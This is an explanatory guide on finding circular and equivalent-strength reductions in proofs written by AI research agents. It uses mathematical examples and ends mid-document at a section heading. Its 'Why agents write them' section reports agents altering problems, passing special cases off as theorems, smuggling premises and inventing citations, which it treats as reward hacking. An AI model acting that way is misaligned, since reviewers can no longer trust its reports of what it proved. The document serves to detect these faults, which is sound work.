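# Detecting circular and equivalent-strength reductions in AI-generated research arguments

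## What circular and equivalent-strength arguments are, and why research agents produce them

A circular argument uses its own conclusion, perhaps reworded, as a premise. An equivalent-strength reduction derives its conclusion from an unproved assumption that is at least as hard to establish as the conclusion. Every step of either can be correct, but the argument still leaves the question unresolved. Aristotle discussed circular arguments, and mathematicians have long checked each other's work for both faults. Research agents, which are AI systems that work on a research question over many steps with little or no human guidance, have made this checking more urgent because they produce many long, orderly arguments whose assumptions someone has to identify. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where these faults have exact definitions.

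In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems, the easiest at middle-school level. One problem was to prove the triangle inequality, a school theorem which says that in any triangle ABC, the sides AB and BC together are longer than AC. A 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the straight segment AC is the shortest path from A to C, that the route through B is another path between the same points, and that the route through B is therefore longer. Each step follows, but the model had only stated a special case of its assumption that the straight segment is the shortest path. The triangle inequality also implies that assumption. Mathematicians define the length of a curve using chains of short straight segments with their corners on the curve, and repeated use of the triangle inequality shows that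 no such chain is shorter than the straight line.

Unlike Gemini's proof, Euclid's proof of the same theorem rests on facts about angles, which a reader can accept before holding any view about paths. Euclid extends AB beyond B to a point D, with BD equal to BC. Because those two sides of triangle BCD are equal, its angles at C and D are equal. Angle ACD is larger than angle BCD, because B lies between A and D. So in triangle ACD, the angle at C is larger than the angle at D. The longer side lies opposite the larger angle, so AD is longer than AC. Since AD equals AB plus BC, AB plus BC is longer than AC.

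### Circularity, equivalent strength, open conditions and plain mistakes

Guo and colleagues define circular reasoning as using the desired conclusion "(or an equivalent reformulation)" as an explicit or hidden premise. *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension* (2026), a French paper on how people judge proofs, gives a smaller example. The theorem is that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, and the circular proof assumes in its first step that those angles are equal. The logic is valid, but it proves only that an isosceles triangle with equal base angles has equal base angles, which is trivial. A reviewer has to compare the theorem with what the proof establishes, because inspecting the steps alone won't reveal the flaw.

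For an equivalent-strength reduction, take the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution; most researchers expect the two to differ. The problem was still drawing attempts at the end of November 2026, when Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, listed a web page that follows a fleet of AI agents attacking it. Suppose an agent offers this:

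1. No efficient algorithm can tell, for every network, whether three colours suffice to colour its points so that no two linked points match.
2. Checking a proposed colouring is easy, so the colouring problem belongs to NP.
3. Some problem therefore belongs to NP and not to P, and the two classes differ.

The inferences are valid, but three-colouring is NP-complete. Complexity theorists proved in the 1970s that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The colouring claim is therefore true exactly when P and NP differ, so the agent has only restated the open problem.

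An assumption can also be stronger than the conclusion. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has been able to prove the converse. A "proof" of P ≠ NP that assumes one-way functions exist therefore starts from a stronger claim than the one it sets out to prove.

This is harder to spot than a circular argument. The colouring premise is about networks and the conclusion is about classes of problems, so a reviewer can't find the flaw by comparing the two statements, or by checking the steps. The reviewer has to know that three-colouring is NP-complete, a theorem the argument never mentions. A reviewer who doesn't know it will probably take the premise for a technical lemma with a proof somewhere in the literature. P versus NP is a relatively easy case, because theorists have catalogued its equivalents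 for fifty years. There may be no such catalogue for a less studied question.

Reasoning from unproved assumptions is still legitimate. A conditional result openly states the unproved assumption it depends on, and number theory has many such results. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For more than a century, mathematicians stated that bound with the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, so the bound no longer needs that condition.

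The prime-counting bound is in fact equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so by strength alone this honest theorem looks just like the colouring argument. The difference lies in what the author tells the reader. Such reductions can even be the main road to a proof. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a sweeping statement about elliptic curves, implies Fermat's Last Theorem. The assumption was at least as strong as the conclusion and seemed out of reach, and Ribet did not announce a proof of Fermat. Andrew Wiles then went after the conjecture and proved enough of it to settle the theorem. A reviewer who finds an equivalent-strength assumption has therefore not shown that the work is worthless, only that its conclusion remains unproved. (Whether the reduction is interesting is a separate matter, and in the colouring case it is not, since any textbook has it.)

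Ordinary mistakes are different because a step is wrong, and a reader who checks every step will find it. Guo and colleagues list the inference from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d, which would turn 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 into the false statement 1 < −3. A sign error has forced the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

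A gap is a missing step, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the conditions for the swap hold. The experts who annotated proofs for *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of advanced proof problems, separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or some added justification can fix. Gaps and equivalent-strength reductions also differ in the size of the repair. A missing step that can be supplied in a paragraph is a gap, but if supplying it would require proving the theorem or something harder, the author has written an equivalent-strength reduction without stating the assumption.

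### What a doubter could accept beforehand

Philosophers call circular reasoning begging the question, or *petitio principii*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone should enjoy unlimited liberty of expressing their sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion in different words. The encyclopedia classes the fault as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what gives someone reason to believe a claim. Logic in the modern sense concerns only what follows from what, and every proposition follows from itself.

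The conclusion of any valid argument is in some sense already in its premises, since they cannot all be true unless it is. If that made an argument circular, Euclid's proof would be as circular as Gemini's. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, treats this as a reason to reject that standard of circularity. Someone with poor mathematical skills may have good reason to accept the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms entail Fermat's Last Theorem, that person's evidence already supports the theorem in a thin sense, but the person does not yet have a justified belief in it. A proof provides the reasoning that leads from the axioms to that belief.

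So the fault concerns the order in which a person could come to believe things. In a 1984 passage that Sgaravatti quotes, Frank Jackson described arguments for which anyone sane who doubted the conclusion would also hold background beliefs that leave the premises without evidence. Such an argument "could be of no use in convincing doubters". Sgaravatti similarly defines an argument as circular, relative to a body of evidence, if someone with that evidence must justifiably believe the conclusion in order to justifiably believe each of the premises. The two accounts differ on the bare "p, therefore p". Jackson's account leaves it out, and he dismissed it as "a waste of breath". Sgaravatti replies, reasonably, that such an argument is a waste of breath because it is circular.

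A circular argument can have no premise that matches its conclusion, as an example from this literature shows. For any claim p and any unrelated claim q, one can argue "p or q; p or not-q; therefore p." The inference is valid and neither premise is identical to p, but together the premises are equivalent to p. A reviewer who looks only for a premise that matches the conclusion will miss the circularity.

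Circularity also depends on what else a person knows. Sgaravatti notes that arguing from the Bible to the existence of God would not be circular for someone who had independent evidence that everything in the Bible is true. Similarly, Gemini's proof would be acceptable to a reader who already had a separate proof that straight lines are shortest. So a reader who suspects a premise should ask what grounds there are for it that do not depend on the conclusion.

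Jackson's account only partly covers equivalent-strength reductions. Someone who doubts that P and NP differ might be persuaded by the colouring claim, because so many people have looked for a fast colouring algorithm and failed, so the argument might not beg the question in Jackson's sense. It still fails as a proof, because the failed searches are evidence for the colouring claim but don't prove it. A reviewer of mathematics therefore needs the stricter notion, which depends on what remains to be proved, however plausible it looks.

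### Why agents write them

A research-level example shows the pattern better than the triangle does. *First Proof* is a set of ten questions that mathematicians drew from their own unpublished work and put to leading models. The first, from Martin Hairer, concerns a probability measure from quantum field theory known as Φ⁴₃. The question is whether shifting every field by a fixed function gives a measure with the same probability-zero events as the original. The answer is no. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, ran the question three times on a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got yes each time. One run relied on the premise that Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to a much simpler measure, the Gaussian free field, for which a classical theorem does give the answer yes. The model called this premise "a fundamental result in constructive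 field theory" without citing a source or deriving it, but it is false in three dimensions. Every step after the premise was correct, but the premise itself was the very point that the question tests.

Hairer had found the same false premise in a stronger model's answer. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call the pattern premise smuggling and found at least one instance in each of their eight proofs, though eight proofs from a mid-range model are weak evidence of how often better models do it. Because its premise is false, the Φ⁴₃ answer is worse than an equivalent-strength reduction, but in both, one confident sentence contains all the difficulty and the reasoning after it is sound.

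Research agents probably produce these arguments partly because of how they are rewarded. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to prove research-level statements, after first cataloguing how ordinary coding agents fail at the task. The ordinary agents often recognised what needed proof but passed over it with phrases such as "clearly, X holds", while spending pages on routine lemmas. They also altered the problem. Some changed a quantifier, some proved a special case and presented it as the theorem, and some strengthened an assumption, which is the direct route to an equivalent-strength reduction. An and colleagues class these alterations as reward hacking, meaning that the model aims at whatever the checker rewards. Here the checker rewards something that looks like a valid proof, and an honest admission that a step could not be done does not look like one.

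This causal explanation is a good guess based on interpreting behaviour, since An and colleagues did not train models under different rewards and compare them. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, holds much the same view. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he said of AI systems that "if you give them a goal, they will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

Restating a hard problem is also far easier than solving it. The "p or q" trick mechanically turns any claim into a pair of different-looking premises. Restatements that use real mathematics are harder to recognise. The literature contains a great many NP-complete problems, and each can be used to write a valid three-line argument like the one about colouring. A model that has learned that literature can readily produce such restatements without any intention to deceive. A long search for a proof will produce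 many correct reductions and few or no solutions, so if the agent has to submit something, it will probably be a reduction.

Agents also check their own work badly. An and colleagues found that when one session both wrote and verified a proof, the model tended to accept its own reasoning, and they name circular reasoning as a result. Moving the check to a separate call of the same model only partly helped. The triangle case is a small counterexample, since Guo and colleagues used the same version of Gemini as their judge, and it labelled the proof circular. But the judge's prompt listed circular reasoning among the possible errors, and the theorem was easy.

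Reviewers also rely on style to judge a paper. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, who would "emphasize the wrong things". A referee could often tell from a page or two that a paper was not worth a week's work. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao said. Polished writing used to be weak evidence of competence and is now almost no evidence, because a model writes about a step it cannot do as confidently as about one it can, and can easily add the phrase "fundamental result".

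### What a proof assistant does

One way to avoid relying on untrustworthy prose is to use a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, notes that Lean is the one most popular among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of verified mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof before anyone considers it settled. The rest of the software can help to find a proof, but only the kernel's check counts. Users can also export the proof and run it through independently written checkers. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. For Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,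 reported three, all standard. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions for trusting such a proof: the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the checkers accept the proof. The kernel addresses only the last condition. If an agent writes the colouring claim into a theorem as a hypothesis and derives from it that P and NP differ, the kernel will correctly accept the theorem, because the implication holds.

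### The order of a reviewer's work

Since the steps may all be valid, a reviewer does best to start with what the argument assumes. The reviewer first draws a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each statement in the argument to those that rely on it. Statements with no incoming arrows are assumed without proof. Among these, the reviewer looks for the key assumption, the one that the conclusion depends on and that contains most of the difficulty. Finding it is quick in the colouring argument but may take most of the review in a hundred-page paper.

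The reviewer next tests how strong that assumption is by fixing a base theory, a set of axioms that nobody in the dispute questions, and trying to derive the assumption from the conclusion. If this succeeds, the two are equivalent; otherwise, the assumption may be stronger, or the reviewer may have missed the derivation. Proof barriers can then help. These are theorems showing that a class of methods cannot settle a given question. If an argument reaches the answer using only those methods, it contains either a mistake or an assumption that supplies what the methods cannot prove. Earlier failed proofs of the same or similar statements suggest where to look for either.

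The reviewer can then divide the remaining work. A proof assistant can check any steps that someone has formalised. AI reviewers, which are language models that check arguments written by people or other models, can search a long text for suspicious premises, but they still accept too many bad proofs. Human referees have to decide whether the theorem is the one the author promised and whether the key assumption is any easier than the original problem.

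## Mapping what an argument assumes

A dependency graph is only as good as the list of statements that goes into it, and authors leave many of their assumptions off the page. A reviewer can recover most of them in six steps:

1. Copy out the claim word for word and compare it with what the last line of the proof establishes.
2. List every premise, including those that come in through definitions, cited theorems, notation and phrases such as "it is well known".
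3. Open each cited source and compare its exact statement and conditions with the use the author makes of it.
4. Draw the graph.
5. Look for cycles.
6. Remove one premise at a time and ask what still follows, to find the key assumption.

### From the claim to the cited sources

Even a sound four-sentence proof has assumptions to find. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport analyzes one from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem, as he quotes it, is that a function f with a positive derivative throughout an interval is increasing on that interval. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval. At some x between them, the derivative of f equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Since the derivative is positive, the slope is too, so f(b) > f(a).

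The last line is about two points, a and b, while the theorem is about a whole interval. The theorem follows by the definition of "increasing", because a and b could have been any two points in the interval, but Spivak leaves the reader to work that out. Here the missing step takes one line. No such step would complete the proof if an agent had to prove something for every n and proved it only for large n, or had to find one constant for all n and found a different one for each. The reviewer should copy the claim from the original problem, not the agent's restatement, since agents sometimes alter the problem. An and colleagues' system compares the two texts word by word and fails the proof if they differ.

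A reviewer can sort the list of premises using the three categories in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026). The support for any step comes from the proof's own text, from outside knowledge such as a published theorem, or from background so trivial that nobody would dispute it. Hidden premises tend to be outside knowledge that looks like trivial background. Spivak's proof has some mild ones. "Let a and b be two points" assumes that the interval contains two points, but the book's definition of an interval allows a single point or none at all. (The theorem still holds in those cases because there is nothing to prove.) The notation (a, b) for an interval assumes that a < b, which Spivak's book describes as "almost always assumed". A phrase like "it is well known" is a citation with no source, and the reviewer should list what follows it as an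 assumption until someone finds the source.

Spivak's second sentence uses the mean value theorem without saying so. That theorem requires f to be continuous on the interval, including its endpoints, and differentiable between them. The hypothesis is only about the derivative, though continuity follows from it by a theorem 36 pages earlier in the book. Lamport recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion.

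The reviewer of an AI-written proof also has to check that the cited source exists. An and colleagues found errors in "a high percentage" of the unchecked citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave in research-level proofs. The models invented theorems, credited results to the wrong people and cited papers that did not contain the claimed statement. In one run without the citation check, the agent based a key step on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes.

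Sun's experiment suggests that tracing sources matters more than general scrutiny. The test set held 21 proofs of *First Proof* questions, ten of them flawed. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed looked rigorous but contained false mathematical statements from areas where the model's knowledge was weak. When Sun made the model expand each step and give a source or proof for every outside result, it rejected all ten. The sample is small, but reviewers of research agents should worry about flawed proofs like the two the model missed.

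### Drawing the graph

An arrow belongs in the graph only if the later statement needs the earlier one. *ProofFlow* (2025), a system for translating proofs into formal language, criticises an earlier method for counting every previous step as a premise of the current one, which makes all proofs look alike. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define premises more strictly, as a set of earlier steps that lets a reader verify the current step but would not if any one of them were removed. When they had language models check each step against its premises alone, the models' accuracy at identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points.

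The graph also shows which other statements are affected when one turns out to be wrong. Every statement the reviewer reaches by following the arrows forward from the error has lost its support, and the rest are unaffected. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step that is valid in itself but built on a wrong premise an accumulation error. It's worth reading on after the first mistake because, as Kong and colleagues observe, model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates them.

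To look for cycles, the reviewer first merges any statements that differ only in wording, then crosses out every statement that everyone accepts or that the author openly assumes. Next, the reviewer crosses out any statement whose premises are all crossed out, and repeats this step until no more can be crossed out. If any statements remain, each has at least one premise that also remains. Because the graph is finite, there must be a cycle among them.

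A graph of the text alone will rarely show a cycle. Mukherjee and colleagues allow links only to earlier steps, so their graphs cannot contain one. A circular argument usually relies on a cited theorem whose own proof uses the conclusion, so the reviewer has to add the proofs of the cited results to the graph, beginning with those closest in subject to the conclusion.

A graph without cycles can still hide an equivalent-strength reduction. The colouring argument for P ≠ NP has none, and there the removal test is more useful. Without the premise that no efficient colouring algorithm exists, all that remains is that the colouring problem belongs to NP, which leaves P ≠ NP untouched. Without the premise that the problem belongs to NP, the argument fails too, but anyone can restore that premise in a sentence. In a tight argument every premise is necessary, so the reviewer also has to ask how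 hard each one would be to prove again, and the hardest is the key assumption. (The next section deals with measuring how hard.)

Removing premises one at a time can mislead when the conclusion is split between two of them, as in the "p or q" argument. It can also mislead when an author supports a claim in two ways that share a hidden assumption, because the claim still seems supported after either one is removed. When single removals give no clear answer, the reviewer should try removing premises in groups.

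### An example: sin x / x and L'Hôpital's rule

L'Hôpital's rule is a calculus tool for ratios in which the top and the bottom both tend to 0. Under suitable conditions, such a ratio has the same limit as the ratio of the two derivatives. For example, in sin x / x, with x in radians, the top and the bottom both tend to 0 as x does. The derivative of sin x is cos x, which is 1 at x = 0, and the derivative of x is 1, so the limit is 1. The University of British Columbia's *Standard Examples*, a page from a calculus textbook, opens with this calculation.

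The claim matches the last line, and every step is correct. The premises are L'Hôpital's rule, the derivative of x and the derivative of sine. For the derivative of sine, a typical source is Clark University's *Trigonometric limits* (2015), a set of course notes. By definition, the derivative at x is the limit of (sin(x + h) − sin x)/h as h tends to 0. The addition formula for sines turns that fraction into

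sin x · (cos h − 1)/h + cos x · (sin h)/h.

For the result to be cos x, (cos h − 1)/h must tend to 0 and (sin h)/h must tend to 1. But the limit of (sin h)/h is what L'Hôpital's rule was supposed to establish. The notes derive the other limit from it as well, by writing (1 − cos h)/h as (sin h)/h times sin h/(1 + cos h). The graph then looks like this:

| Statement | What its proof relies on |
|---|---|
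| L: sin x / x tends to 1 | L'Hôpital's rule, the derivative of x, D |
| D: the derivative of sin x is cos x | the addition formula, C, L |
| C: (cos h − 1)/h tends to 0 | the identity sin² h + cos² h = 1, L |

The reviewer can cross out L'Hôpital's rule, the derivative of x, the addition formula and the identity, since all of them have proofs that do not involve L. Of the remaining statements, L depends on D, D depends on C and L, and C depends on L. These dependencies form two cycles, one from L to D and back to L, and a longer one from L to D to C and back to L.

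The removal test picks out D as the key assumption, because the other two premises of L are easy to restore. The calculation uses D only at x = 0, where the derivative of sine is by definition the limit of (sin h − sin 0)/h. Since sin 0 = 0, this is the limit of (sin h)/h, so the key assumption is the same as the conclusion.

The Math Doctors' *Limit of sin(x)/x*, from a question-and-answer site, calls this use of the rule circular. The University of British Columbia page doesn't mention the circularity, although a footnote there points out the same fault in another example, the limit of (qˣ − 1)/x. The sine example is harmless as practice in applying the rule, but it isn't a proof.

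The Clark notes prove L by comparing areas. For a small positive angle h, a sector of the unit circle has area h/2. It contains a triangle of area ½ sin h cos h and lies inside a triangle of area ½ tan h. It follows that (sin h)/h lies between cos h and 1/cos h, both of which tend to 1 as h tends to 0. No step relies on D, so this proof avoids the short cycle.

Siadat (2017), in *Area Inside the Circle*, points out that calculus books derive the sector's area from the area of the whole circle. They find the circle's area by integrating √(1 − x²) with the substitution x = sin θ, which uses the derivative of sine. So D depends on L, L on the sector's area, the sector's area on the circle's area, and the circle's area on D. Someone checking only one chapter would miss this circularity.

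Siadat breaks this longer cycle by using lengths in place of areas. In a unit circle, an angle θ cuts off an arc of length θ. When the arc is approximated by many short chords, each chord is shorter than its horizontal and vertical parts together, and over the whole arc those parts add up to 1 − cos θ and sin θ. So θ lies between sin θ and sin θ + (1 − cos θ). Dividing by sin θ gives the limit without assuming any area, because (1 − cos θ)/sin θ tends to 0. The area of the circle then follows from L.

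### Changing the definition of sine

The cycle also disappears if sine has a different definition. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5-14* (2025) defines it by a power series, an infinite sum of powers of x:

sin x = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + …

and defines cosine as 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − …. A general theorem allows term-by-term differentiation of any power series inside its range of convergence, and these two converge for every x. Differentiating the sine series gives the cosine series. In the graph, D now relies on the series and the general theorem, whose proof involves no trigonometry. The reviewer can cross out D, and then L. The L'Hôpital proof has not changed by a single word, and it is no longer circular. (It is now a detour, since dividing the series by x gives 1 − x²/3! + …, which plainly tends to 1.)

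Under the new definition, someone who asked about triangles and circles needs a proof that this series is the same sine. Gresham, Wyatt and Crawford (2019) give one in *Essential Trigonometry Without Geometry*. They show that the cosine series is positive at 0 and negative at 2, so it has a smallest positive zero between them, which they call Q. They prove that sine repeats every 4Q. Then they compute the area of a quarter of the unit circle by the substitution x = sin θ and get Q/2, so Q is π/2. Siadat objects to this substitution in calculus books, but it is legitimate here because they have already obtained the derivative of sine from the series. An appendix connects the series to the sine of the unit circle.

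Whether a theorem's proof is circular therefore depends on the definitions and earlier proofs it uses, so the graph has to record which ones the author chose. *Is it really circular to prove the sinx/x limit with L'Hopital?*, a thread started by FeDeX_LaTeX, ended without agreement, largely because the participants started from different definitions of sine. If an agent writes only "since the derivative of sin x is cos x", the reviewer can't tell whether the proof is circular and should ask for the definition and the derivation. If there is no answer, it is safest to assume the usual textbook ones.

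### Signs of a misplaced burden

A full map takes time, but some features of the text suggest where to start, such as how much space each step gets. An and colleagues normally require their agent to tag the hardest original steps and write them out in full. They dropped this requirement on two probability problems that each needed a lower bound and a matching upper bound. The agent worked out the lower bound, which was easier, and only sketched the upper bound. Two problems are too few to show how often this happens, but a reviewer can still use the pattern with little effort. The reviewer can note beside each statement in the graph how many lines the author spends on it, then look first at the hard statements with the fewest lines.

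Another sign is a lemma that restates the goal in new vocabulary. Suppose an agent is trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its main lemma is that for every even n above 2, the set of primes below n overlaps its reflection about n/2. Reflecting a number p about n/2 gives n − p, so the lemma means that for every such n, some prime p has n − p prime as well. This is Goldbach's conjecture in the language of symmetry. A reliable way to detect such a restatement is to replace every new term in the lemma with its definition, simplify, and compare the result with the goal.

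A new definition can also include the property the agent wants to prove. The agent might define a "prime pairing" as a rule that assigns to each even n above 2 a prime p such that n − p is prime, then write, "Fix a prime pairing." The definition itself is harmless, but "fix" assumes that such a rule exists, which is again Goldbach's conjecture. Lamport's principle is that whoever chooses something in a proof must prove that it exists, and a reviewer can apply this to each "let", "fix" and "choose".

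None of these signs is conclusive. Gresham and colleagues define cosine as the derivative of sine, so D holds by definition in their paper. This is legitimate only because they go on to prove that the functions they have defined are the familiar sine and cosine. When a definition makes a hard claim easy, the reviewer should look for where the author does the work that the definition postponed, and be suspicious if it is missing.

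### Structured proofs

Much of the mapping would be unnecessary if authors drew the graph themselves. Lamport has urged them to do so since the 1990s. In his first essay on this, *How to Write a Proof*, he recalled that his own prose proofs about computer systems became so complex that he could no longer keep track of what he had proved. He turned to hierarchical structure, which programmers already used to manage complexity.

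In a structured proof, every step has a number and a short justification that cites each fact it uses by number or name. If the justification needs more detail, it becomes a numbered proof of its own, one level down. The last step at every level is "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement being proved at that level, so the author cannot stop at f(b) > f(a) and leave the theorem to the reader. Each citation is an arrow in the graph and may point only to an earlier step at the same level or at an enclosing level. For example, the proof of step 3.3.4 may use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3. Following this rule prevents cycles within the text, although an outside theorem can still introduce one.

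Structured proofs take more space and have to be written carefully. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof was about 40% longer than the original, even before he expanded any step into a lower level. By writing a structured proof, Lamport rediscovered an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem. (The theorem says that if each of two sets can be matched one-to-one with part of the other, then the two can be matched completely.) A mathematician who later looked for the error by the same method missed it at first, and found it only after hours of work, while typing up his handwritten proof for Lamport.

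One referee called a set of Lamport's long structured proofs "very tedious" and complained that they did not separate the routine manipulations from the surprising parts. Another, who read them from the top level down, found the structure very helpful and thought it might be the only way to present long proofs both readably and in detail. The first referee's complaint matters at least to a reviewer looking for the key assumption, because a proof that treats every step alike can hide that assumption just as prose can. Lamport treats most objections to the style as emotional, but his suggestion to start each level with a short sketch of the main idea meets much of this one.

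The evidence that structured proofs catch errors is mostly Lamport's own experience, with no controlled comparison. They still make sense as a compromise. Lamport's *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)* places them between ordinary prose, which makes it easy to "prove" something false, and mechanical checking, which makes it hard to prove anything.

Research agents can write the extra pages with little effort, so the burden shifts to the reviewer, who has to read them. An agent can also follow the format but justify the one step that matters with only "by standard results". Reviewers can reasonably ask for a structured top level for the whole argument, a source for every outside fact, and full lower levels only around the key assumption.

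### Where mapping fails

Nobody draws every arrow correctly in a very long argument. *Explorable Proofs* (2026), a system that turns written proofs into interactive ones, extracts the graph automatically through a formal version in Lean. On one proof it recovered 19 of 22 arrows, or 86%. That may be good enough for an overview, but a cycle is visible only if every arrow in it is there. A method that missed arrows independently at that rate would show Siadat's four-arrow cycle only a little more than half the time. Methods can also add spurious arrows. When Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identify the premises in solutions to competition problems, it found 90% of the true links, but about three in ten of the links it reported were wrong. Newer models probably do better, but research proofs are much longer than those solutions. A reviewer of a hundred-page paper will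 usually do best to map the main theorems first and go into detail only where the difficulty seems to be.

When an argument leaves background knowledge unstated, a reviewer may fail to verify a valid proof or may accept one with a real gap. One valid proof in Sun's set had a step that required a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group, to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area take this for granted, but the general definition does not guarantee it. Sun's checker did not add the assumption, so it could not verify the proof. It failed on three of the eleven valid proofs for similar reasons. A more lenient reviewer makes the opposite mistake and fills a gap with whatever premise makes the argument work. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs (2026)* describes a pipeline that does this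 for short everyday arguments, supplying premises such as "Odor is a negative environmental impact." More than one premise can usually fill a gap, and the one the reviewer picks may be weaker than what the author relied on. It is better to write down the weakest statement that would close the gap, mark it as the reviewer's addition, and ask the author to prove it.

The hardest assumptions to map are those spread over many small steps. Let S(n) be the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, and suppose an agent tries to prove by induction that S(n) is O(n), which means that it never exceeds some fixed multiple of n. The agent notes that S(1) is 1, which satisfies the claim, and that if S(n) is O(n), then adding n + 1, which is also O(n), gives another O(n). It concludes that the claim holds for every n. But S(n) equals n(n + 1)/2, which outgrows any fixed multiple of n. The proof works only if the multiple stays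 the same throughout, and each addition raises it slightly. No line of the proof states that assumption, so the removal test cannot find it. The reviewer finds it by writing out the multiple as a constant C. If S(n) ≤ Cn, then S(n + 1) ≤ Cn + n + 1, which is at most C(n + 1) only while n + 1 ≤ C.

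## Judging whether an assumption is as strong as the conclusion

Once the map has picked out a key assumption, one can test whether the conclusion implies it in return, which would make the two equivalent. This test is far too easy to pass to show that the argument has made no progress, because any two theorems imply each other. If P and Q are both theorems, one can derive Q from P by ignoring P and writing out the proof of Q, and derive P from Q the same way. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Lean, where "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent because the library Mathlib proves both. More unrelated pairs will pass as AI systems get better at proving things.

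Testing only whether the assumption implies the conclusion is no better. When an argument derives its conclusion from one unproved assumption and established facts, the assumption implies the conclusion, so it is logically at least as strong. This is true of good and bad reductions alike. A reviewer wants to know how hard the assumption is to establish, which logic doesn't directly measure. Three partial repairs restrict the axioms, the computing time or the outside facts that a proof of equivalence may use.

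### A weaker base theory

Nikolaou (2026) writes in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* that reverse mathematics, a branch of logic, measures the axioms a theorem needs. To compare two statements, a logician fixes a base theory too weak to prove either and uses it to derive each from the other. Geometers did something similar when they used only Euclid's other axioms to compare his parallel postulate with other claims.

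The usual base theory is RCA₀. Roughly, it guarantees that a set of whole numbers exists only if a computer program can decide which numbers belong to it, perhaps by consulting sets that already exist. Take two principles:

- **Limits.** Every increasing sequence of fractions that stays below some bound has a limit.
- **Lists.** Whenever a rule lists whole numbers one after another without repeats, the set of all the numbers on the list exists.

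Ordinary mathematics proves both statements, so they are trivially equivalent there, but RCA₀ proves neither. For instance, a program can list all the programs that eventually halt by running every program a little at a time, but no program can decide which ones halt, so RCA₀ cannot prove that the set of halting programs exists.

To get the list principle from the limit principle, let the list be f(0), f(1), f(2), …, and add up the fractions 1/2^f(0), 1/2^f(1), 1/2^f(2), …. The running total increases and never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so it has a limit c. To find out whether a number k is on the list, we go down the list until the running total is less than 1/2^k short of c. If k appeared after that, it would add 1/2^k and push the total above c. So k is on the list only if it has already appeared, which we can check in finitely many steps.

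In the other direction, given a bounded increasing sequence of fractions, a program can list every fraction smaller than at least one term. By the list principle, these fractions form a set, and one can find the limit to any accuracy by finding where the set stops.

This equivalence is informative because the base theory, RCA₀, cannot prove either principle on its own, so each derivation needs the other principle. RCA₀ can, however, prove the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous curve running from below zero to above it must cross zero. That theorem is therefore weaker than the limit principle, although calculus courses present both as basic facts about the real line.

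The method has limits for a reviewer because it measures only the axioms a theorem needs. A theorem that needs only weak axioms can still take centuries to prove, and a particular proof may use much more than the theorem needs. Nikolaou formalised several proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's and Goldbach's rest on a weak theory of arithmetic, while Furstenberg's, which uses topology, nominally rests on axioms about sets of sets. But when Nikolaou ran Furstenberg's proof on supposedly complete lists of primes, it produced the same missing prime as Euclid's. So if an agent's argument has a very strong premise, it's worth asking whether a weaker one would be enough.

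Research papers usually have no formal base theory available. A reasonable substitute is everything specialists accept, except any proof of the assumption or the conclusion.

### A limit on the cost of the reduction

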